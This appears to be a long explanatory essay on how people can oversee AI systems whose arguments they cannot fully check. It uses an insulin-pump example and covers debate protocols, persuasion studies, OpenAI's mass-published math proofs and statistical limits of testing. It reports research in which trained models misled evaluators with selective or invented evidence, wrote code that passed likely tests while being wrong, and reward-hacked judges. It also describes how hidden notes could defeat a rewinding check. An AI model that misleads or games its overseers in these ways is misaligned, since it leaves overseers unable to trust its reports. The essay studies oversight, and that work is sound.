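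The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 95 steps are each 99.9% likely to be right and five are each only 90% likely. The whole argument has a 54% chance of being right. If the engineer can raise the five weak steps to 99%, that chance rises to 86% without any work on the other 95. So it helps to know where each premise came from before checking anything.

Redundancy also helps, and it helps more when it is applied to each step than to the argument as a whole. Suppose the AI system offers two separate arguments of 100 steps each, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one argument is entirely right is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. If the system instead uses those 200 pieces of reasoning to give two independent justifications for each step of a single argument, a step fails only when both of its justifications are wrong. That happens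 one time in 10,000, so the whole argument is about 99% likely to hold. Two separate arguments are less reliable because one error anywhere in each is enough to ruin both.

A second justification adds much less confidence if it shares a premise with the first. The AI system's figure of 40 minutes may come from the same model of insulin absorption as its simulation of 2,000 patients. If that model has an 80% chance of being right, the written argument and the simulation together can't give the overseer more than 80% confidence, and neither can ten more arguments based on the same model. A single chain of argument can be safer if its steps share one premise than if they rely on a hundred separate premises, but a second chain that uses the same premise adds little. To become more confident, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as nurses' measurements of how fast blood sugar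 falls.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The procedure assumes that the engineer can find mistakes in an argument she couldn't have written. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human approval, thinks people usually can. Commenting on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, he says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them. He adds that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he can write it.

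Wentworth uses the halting problem as a counterexample to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts. He thinks people get the idea from problems like solving equations, where answers are easy to check, and wrongly extend it to everything else.

One reply is that an overseer doesn't have to be able to judge every proposal. Christiano compares the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a pile is barely over six inches, it is very hard to tell that it is tall enough, but you can ask for a taller one. In the same way, you can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Other commenters add that whoever produces the answer should have to supply evidence for it, just as you can ask someone who claims that a huge number has exactly two prime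 factors for those factors.

The pump engineer can use this advice by refusing an argument she can't follow and asking for a design that is easier to argue for, perhaps one with a lower cap on the total dose over four hours. But she will also turn down some good proposals that have no simple justification.

Wentworth answers that asking again works for borderline cases, but not against someone who is looking for cases that will fool you. He thinks the everyday examples are easy only because nobody has to catch every mistake. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing a mistake in it meant a death sentence. He also thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

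Christiano replies that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching problems is enough for delegation. He thinks software is hard to check mostly because a flaw could be anywhere. Confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone points it out, which AI systems can do. He had looked at some entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone showed it to them.

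Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, because people mostly wouldn't notice the cases where it fails. He suggests that juries often can't tell which lawyer is right even after one has pointed out the flaw in the other's case. Another commenter thinks juries are unreliable for other reasons, such as ignoring the criteria they are supposed to apply. Christiano proposes looking at areas where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice says a program has a security hole and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

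Much of this disagreement is about how good a check has to be, which depends on the decision. Suppose a reviewer never rejects a right proposal and catches half of the wrong ones. If the engineer thought a proposal was 15% likely to be right, a pass from this reviewer would raise that to 26%, enough for a hospital trial with a threshold of 20%. For a release she needs 99%, and if she started at 50%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99% of wrong proposals to get her there. Christiano's "meaningful chance" is therefore enough for the trial but far too low for the release.

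A commenter raises what seems to be the harder problem. Each flaw an AI system points out may be easy to confirm, but fixing them one by one never shows that none are left. The engineer can confirm that the alarm is too late and move it, and still not know about the third hour of insulin. She needs some reason to think the search would have found any remaining problems, for instance that it finds most of the errors her colleagues plant.

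Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people can't judge a very capable system's plans by inspecting them, because they act on a world that people understand only partly. Such a system would be useful because it could work out things its overseers can't, which is also why they couldn't foresee what its plans would do. A club chess player has a mild version of this problem. He can check a forced checkmate in three moves but may have no idea why a chess engine suggests a quiet pawn move. One commenter on Wentworth's post makes the related point that seeing a whole plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message.

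The reply is again that overseers can choose what to ask for, and could request many small pieces of work that people can check instead of one large plan. That would help with a dosing program that has clear rules. It helps less when the important consequences come from how the pieces combine, or when the overseer needs a plan that she can't check.

Research mathematics gives each side some support. In the First Proof test in February 2026, AI systems attempted ten research-level problems whose answers the organisers had encrypted. Some solutions looked credible at first, but Scientific American reported that experts were questioning them almost as soon as the answers came out, and that proper vetting would take days. That is still short compared with the years that a couple of the problems had been open. But the checkers were specialists, and OpenAI accepts in *Our First Proof submissions*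 (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Expert review can fail too. *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes how *Physics Letters B* published an article based on work by OpenAI's GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to realise that the article was wrong, and he warned of papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct".

### What being persuaded is worth

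An argument can also mislead the person judging it. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by training small language models on human approval, then giving people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. The training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 on programming tasks. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

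Those models are old and weak by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. Still, the study measured the evaluators' false-pass rate, which is what an overseer most needs to know about herself, and found that it rose when developers trained a model to please evaluators.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

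The systems' arguments may still have been correct, since people also change their minds when they hear good reasons. In a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand that Retraction Watch discusses, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. *Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, though the researchers say their reanalysis supports the original findings. We can't tell from a count of changed opinions or donations whether the reasons were good or bad.

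An experimenter can find out whether an AI system is more persuasive when it is right only by having it argue for both true and false claims and comparing how often it succeeds. Suppose an adviser persuades the engineer of 80% of the true claims it argues for and 70% of the false ones. If she initially gave a claim a 50% chance of being true, being persuaded should raise that only to 53%. A less persuasive adviser that convinces her of 50% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones should raise it to 83%. So a system can become more persuasive while her being convinced becomes weaker evidence that a claim is true.

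There are some cheap precautions. The engineer can write down what she thinks of version 5, and what would change her mind, before she reads the AI system's case for it. She can give a colleague the bare list of premises without the prose around them. She can also ask the same system for the best case for keeping version 4. If she would have signed that one too, she has learned that the writing is good and very little about insulin. (Debate between AI systems develops this idea further.)

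### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than mathematicians could read. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

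Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies and, in one case, updating a citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised that one error led to three withdrawals and that he expected people to find more errors.

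Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says that outside experts did. Either way, the error was found after publication.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or about 0.4%, but this doesn't measure the error rate because hardly anyone had read them yet. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI repaired far more manuscripts than it withdrew on the first day, which fits his expectation.

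*‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) reports that 300 main results have been formalised in Lean, out of 719 remaining manuscripts (about 42%). This is a share of manuscripts, so it doesn't show how many of the 372 families have a checked main result. The formal statements also need checking. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements match the original problems. In OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes formalisation, the Lean code turned out to differ from the written proof.

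One of the most striking results in the release shows how much the structure of support matters. The result is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to exclude. It has a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error in translating the claim into Lean. The four other papers in the release that cite this result therefore have a fairly solid premise.

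The other result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. A reader who gives the 62 pages and each of those two results a 90% chance of being right, and treats the three as independent, should give the whole proof about 73%. The same model wrote all three, so they may share mistakes.

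Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of attempts affects how far anyone should trust the successes. Suppose, for illustration, that the model correctly solved 335 of its 4,000 problems and produced a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. A screening process that caught 99% of the wrong proofs would still let through about 37, so about one in ten of the 372 results OpenAI had to publish would be wrong.

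Many readers couldn't understand the papers well enough to look for errors. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. That is a reason to examine the result closely, but the model's dismissal needs checking as much as the proof does.

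A mathematician who can't follow a proof can't check it step by step. She can ask for a clearer version, wait for a formal proof whose statement she can read, or avoid relying on the result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty of the manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would at least have shown people where to start.

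OpenAI was more cautious with a later result. On 26 October it said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced before releasing it. This may spare mathematicians another round of withdrawals. But until the proof is released, nobody else can check its steps, so anyone who believes the result has to trust OpenAI.

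## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The engineer could find the gaps in the written argument for version 5 because it was short and about things she understands. If the AI system sends her a thousand pages instead, she can't read them all carefully, and a colleague who says they contain an error can't help much unless he can point to it. A second AI system might be able to locate the error for her.

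### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each side does best by picking the single objection that matters most, so neither brings up beaches or average temperatures. The debate ends at a statement the judge can assess, when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change his mind.

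The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system that lies loses the debate, and training should push both systems towards honesty. They say whether the claim is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

When the claim does hold, one small check can settle a very large question. For example, the simulation of version 5 covered 60,000 patient-days. Alice claims that none of them contained a severe low, and Bob says that one did. The engineer has time to rerun only one day. Alice must commit to a figure for each half of the days, and Bob picks the half where he says her figure is wrong. They then split that half and repeat the process. After at most 16 splits they disagree about a single day, and the engineer reruns it. If it contains a severe low, Alice's claim was false.

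Irving and colleagues use the same halving trick to count prime numbers, which illustrates their main theoretical result. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone, and more if an AI system gives him a solution to check. If two systems can keep exchanging objections, he can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, an amateur Go player can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but he can watch two champions play on from it and count the score.

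The result assumes that both debaters play optimally, finding the best possible statement at every turn, however much computation that takes. Bob can name the right half of the patient-days only because he has run all 60,000 himself. If he couldn't run them all, the theorem would give no reason to expect him to win. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real systems to handle everything in PSPACE.

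### The trials with human debaters

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both debaters and judge. The questions included physics puzzles about icebergs or a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters used various tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Debaters could be evasive, so a new format made both sides state explicit claims and defend one of them in the next round. A debater could also say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited him. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

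Barnes and Christiano found no rule to stop the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument with many steps and a fatal error that neither side knows how to locate. They give a recipe for constructing one. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should also be one that would help the debater a lot if it were false and everyone assumed it was true. The debater then defends that claim with another one chosen in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several useful falsehoods, which make a false answer easy to defend. The debater doesn't know which claims are false and so can't give them away, and the opponent may be no better placed to find them.

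The honest debater can only say that every step in such an argument has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them is wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. The judge can't just refuse long arguments either, because honest arguments can also be long. Researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of the structure already took about 30 claims. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

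### One bad range in a thousand

Suppose Alice claims that a certain huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A number that isn't prime has a factor no bigger than its square root, so Alice splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into a thousand ranges and claims that each is free of factors. All of these claims are true except the one about the range that contains the smaller prime.

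Bob knows that she is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to find them. So Bob knows that one of the thousand ranges is bad, but not which one.

Suppose the judge can search one range a day and has ten days. If he picks ten ranges at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. For a 95% chance he would have to search 950 ranges, which would make the debate almost unnecessary. Ten clean ranges are also weak evidence that Alice is right. He would see them 99% of the time if she were wrong and every time if she were right, so a judge who began at 50% should now be 50.3% sure that she is right.

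Barnes and Christiano use a similar example, but don't think it would defeat debate. Bob could explain why the test works, and a judge might see that this proof is much easier to check than a search for factors. With the physics puzzles, they found no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust a big argument only if checking random steps would reveal a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is fairly small, or if it is robust, meaning that the conclusion fails only when many steps fail. For example, Alice's 1,000-step argument might be robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if at least 100 steps were wrong. If the conclusion were false, ten random checks would find a wrong step about 65% of the time, and 44 checks would find one 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that for many important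 decisions nobody can supply an argument like this.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier job than finding the flaw. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The next example applies this to the huge number, with Alice reaching the thousand ranges by splitting the search into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again.

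1. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob gives his probability that it is, which is 0 because of his test. The protocol draws a random answer using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her claim. Here it can't match, so she gets nothing.
2. She says whether Bob's figure is too high, about right or too low, and divides the search into ten big ranges.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all ten together. He says that exactly one is bad and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 90% chance of being clean.
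4. The protocol draws a random set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the original claim. If his figures for the parts didn't fit his figure for the whole, and Alice had named the direction of the error, she would gain on average. His figures do fit, so she gains nothing.
5. Alice picks a big range to continue with, and Bob has to stand by his 90%. She divides it into ten, and he gives probabilities that make each part 99% likely to be clean. She picks one and divides it again, and this time each part is 99.9% likely to be clean.
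6. She picks one of these, says that 99.9% is too low, and the human judge searches it. If it is clean, she gains the difference between 1 and 0.999, which is 0.001. If it contains the factor, she loses 0.999.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. In 999 debates out of 1,000 she gains 0.001, and in the remaining one she loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. If she had admitted at the start that the number wasn't prime, she would have received the opening reward.

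The general guarantee depends on how fragile an argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. A search divided into ten ranges is more fragile. If the result for each range has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 100%, so ρ is 10.

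Their theorem has a half about usefulness and a half about safety. Let *d* be the number of times the argument divides. If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average payoff to at most

P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

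where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. If Alice is right only half the time, this limit is about half of what an honest Alice can count on. People training the systems could therefore use her average payoff to tell whether she usually answers correctly.

Only the half about usefulness needs stability. Suppose the number really is prime, and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice knows that every range is clean, but she can win only the 0.001 at the end. If the people running the debate had set ρ at 4, they would expect an honest prover to earn at least 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, and would therefore reject her true claim. When Alice's argument is false, Bob can spread his doubt over the subclaims in the same way whether or not the argument is stable, so instability doesn't help her get it accepted.

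The theorem assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, and it is useful for training only if training leads the systems to the strategies it describes. Its guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a prover could do well overall and still be wrong about the one release that matters. With ρ at 4 and ten divisions, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only about one part in four million, which could be very hard to detect. The bound on Bob's computing also includes a factor of eight for each subclaim in a division, which comes to 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

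An earlier preprint of the proof defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three authors listed on the July 2026 version, found and fixed the error.

### Checking without an honest opponent

Debate also needs one of the two systems to be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that an overseer can sometimes check a conclusion using a single system that she doesn't trust. Suppose the conclusion comes from a long calculation that uses thousands of human judgements. Roughly, the system commits to an answer for every judgement and proves that the calculation gives the stated result with those answers. The overseer then asks people to make a few of the judgements, chosen at random, and compares their answers with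 the system's.

This works if the calculation is robust, meaning that errors in a small share of the judgements can't change the result. If errors in up to 1% of them can't change it, a false result means that more than 1% are wrong, and 300 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time, whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten million. But the search for factors isn't robust, because a single wrong range changes the answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind can work for every calculation that relies on outside judgements.

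Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work of checking by having the overseer save and restore an AI system's state. The overseer asks one question, rewinds the system and asks another, so the system can't fit its second answer to the first. In their experiment, a small program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The verifier consulted this program about 76 times to check calculations that used it up to 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes anywhere that the overseer doesn't rewind, which would be hard to rule out for an agent with internet access.

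The pump company might also want to convince a regulator without handing over patients' medical records. A zero-knowledge proof would do this, since it convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that such proofs are impossible in general when the claim depends on outside judgements or experiments, even if the verifier has plenty of time. The result also applies to debate. In one of their examples, the verifier can independently confirm a laboratory result about a secret drug molecule only by submitting the molecule for testing, which reveals it.

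They get around this by having the laboratory or doctor digitally sign every answer. The AI can then prove that it holds signed answers supporting its conclusion without revealing them. This relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and on the signer, who must sign only genuine answers and keep the key private. The method doesn't need a robust calculation or an honest opponent. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) reports a further limit on public checks that use no randomness, even when the calculation is robust.

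### How well people and models judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. It finds that debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

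Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. In each session, they answered once before and once after hearing and questioning an AI. In 448 sessions the AI was two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides, and in another 448 it was a single copy that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points, and the single adviser lowered it slightly. When people began with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time.

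Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, and about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Debate again helped and a single adviser didn't. The researchers also used AI models weaker than the debaters as judges, with mixed results:

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
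|---|---|---|
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.9% → 90.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% left people only 7.6 points above the 50% they would have reached by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's fall after debate could be due to chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the confident ones, gave 65.3%. Confidence was somewhat informative, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

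In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test both conditions before relying on an AI judge.

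Google DeepMind has also used debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge deciding which answers to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up better as training continued. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left the critic less room to explain complicated flaws.

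None of these results is close to what the engineer needs for a release. If a debate's verdict were right 70% of the time whichever side was true, it would raise her confidence from 50% to 70%, and she needs 99%. The experiments with people also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, which is too little room to hide an error among a thousand steps.

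### When she can neither refute nor verify

Suppose the engineer gets a long argument that version 5 is safe for patients with kidney disease. She can't find anything wrong with it, and neither can her colleagues or a second AI system. The argument is too long to check in full, and she can learn little from spot checks because one wrong step could invalidate the conclusion.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a case for not acting on such arguments in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric version of ancient history, then just as convinced by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, a skilled arguer could persuade him of nearly anything. He argues that if false arguments would seem as good to someone as true ones, the fact that an argument seems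 good isn't evidence for its conclusion, and the person should keep their original view. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

This also shuts out true arguments. The engineer would get no help from the AI system where it understands more than she does, and patients would stay on version 4 even if version 5 were better. Her starting view may not deserve the protection either, since she may have picked it up from an argument she never checked. But knowing this doesn't help her tell the true arguments from the false ones. Prover-estimator debate makes a similar tradeoff when it rejects true claims with fragile arguments.

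A reasonable compromise is to require more confidence when the stakes are higher. Say that she was 50% sure of version 5 for these patients before she read the argument, and that she treats the argument as no evidence. If her thresholds are the same as before, 50% is enough for a week's trial in hospital, which needs 20%, but not for a release, which needs 99%. She can run the trial and collect measurements without deciding whether she believes the argument. Meanwhile, she can ask the AI system for a shorter argument, or one that would still hold if a few of its steps were wrong.

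This compromise has a weakness, because the argument may be about the stakes. Her threshold is 99% because a wrong release would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good. Suppose the AI system again argues irrefutably, this time that version 4 has a hidden fault that will soon injure thousands of people. If she accepts that replacing it would do 9,900 units of good instead of 1, her threshold falls from 99% to 1%, and she would release version 5 without any new evidence that it is safe. So she should apply Alexander's rule to claims about the stakes too, and count only the benefits she has some independent reason to expect.

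The emergency could still be real. But the claim that version 4 has a particular fault is much narrower than the claim that version 5 is safe. She can test for the fault by running some old pumps on the bench under the conditions that are supposed to trigger it. While she waits for the results, she can ask patients to do extra finger-prick tests, which will be only a minor inconvenience if the argument turns out to be wrong.

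## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The AI system's test results include 60,000 simulated patient-days without a severe episode of low blood sugar. To judge whether that is enough, the engineer should decide the highest failure rate she could accept, then calculate how many patient-days without a severe episode would rule out a higher rate.

### From a failure rate to a number of tests

Suppose version 5 causes a severe low on a fraction *p* of patient-days. If the days are independent, the chance that a test of *n* days contains no severe low is

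(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the daily chance of a failure is a small number *p*, the chance of *n* clean days in a row depends almost entirely on *p* times *n*, and it falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean days, any failure rate above about 3/*n* would have made that result less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show with this confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an overseer needs about 30,000 clean days.

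A version with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would produce a clean test at most one time in 20. To reduce that to one time in 100, she would need to replace the 3 with 4.6 and run 46,000 days. A clean test doesn't by itself let her be 95% sure that the rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what she believed before the test.

One severe low in 10,000 patient-days sounds rare, and for a single patient it comes to one every 27 years. But if 20,000 people wear the pump, it comes to two a day. The engineer should therefore decide how many severe lows a year she could defend across all users, and work backwards from there:

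| Severe lows per patient-day | Severe lows a year among 20,000 users | Clean patient-days needed to rule this out | Time with 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,300 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 730 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 73 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7 | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 3,650,000 | 2 | 11 million | 30 years |

Suppose she could defend two severe lows a year. The simulation rules out only rates above 1 in 20,000, which would still allow one a day. The bench test covered 700 pump-days, enough to rule out a fault that occurs more than about once in 230 pump-days. The hospital trial would cover 210 patient-days and rule out only rates above 1 in 70. A trial that small provides almost no evidence about rare injuries, but it can show her how fast blood sugar falls at the dose limit, which she also needs to know.

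A good version can fail a test like this by bad luck. If version 5 caused one severe low in 100,000 patient-days, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one in 30,000. A test of 78,000 days that allowed up to three would rule out the same rate of 1 in 10,000 and would fail this version less than 1% of the time. She has to fix the length and the number of severe lows allowed before she starts. If she extends the test whenever the results look bad, she gives the system extra chances to pass.

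### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand.

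*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the reliability people demand of critical software is often more than anyone can demonstrate, even though some of that software may be as reliable as its makers hope. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

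A clean record also predicts less about the future than most people expect. Suppose the engineer starts with no idea what *p* is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean days, the chance that the next *m* days are also clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 30,000 clean patient-days, she should therefore expect only about a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean. With 20,000 users, those next 30,000 patient-days will take a day and a half.

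Her prior knowledge of version 5 can also make a large difference. Suppose she is 90% sure that it has no serious dosing fault, and assigns the other 10% to a fault that occurs on one patient-day in 1,000. If that fault existed, 3,000 clean days would be only 5% likely, so a clean test raises her odds from 9:1 to 180:1, or 99.4%. But if the possible fault occurs on only one patient-day in a million, 3,000 clean days are 99.7% likely even with the fault, and she is still 90% sure afterwards. Testing can rule out frequent faults, but her confidence that there are no rare ones has to come from something other than testing.

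Some of the evidence can come from the proof. If its assumptions hold, the corrected Lean theorem rules out doses over the limit for every input, including inputs that would turn up only once in a billion days. The overseer can then focus her tests on those assumptions and on the ways a dose within the limit can still hurt someone.

The pump's design can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a severe low happens only if the pump gives too much insulin and the alarm also fails. If 3,000 failure-free trials of each show that neither fails more than once in 1,000 days, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million days. She would then need 6,000 trials instead of three million. But the dosing code and the alarm in version 5 use the same glucose sensor, so one bad reading can cause both failures and she can't multiply the rates.

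Version 4 has already run for millions of patient-days. That record is good evidence about the parts that version 5 keeps, such as the motor, as long as the new software uses them in the same way. It may not, because it adjusts the dose every five minutes and so may start the motor far more often than before. The record is no evidence about the new way of predicting blood sugar. Littlewood and Strigini considered combining test results with other evidence, such as experience with earlier versions, and concluded that this raises the level of reliability people can justify, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

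### Independent trials and realistic conditions

The 60,000 patient-days come from only 2,000 virtual patients. If a fault affects people whose bodies respond to insulin in an unusual way, a patient who gets through one day safely will probably get through all thirty, so the other 29 days add little evidence. If we count patients instead of days, the bound is 3 in 2,000. Version 5 could therefore be dangerous for up to 30 of the pump's 20,000 users, and the simulation could still have missed the problem.

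Simulating another million virtual patients would not reveal an error in the model of insulin absorption that they all share.

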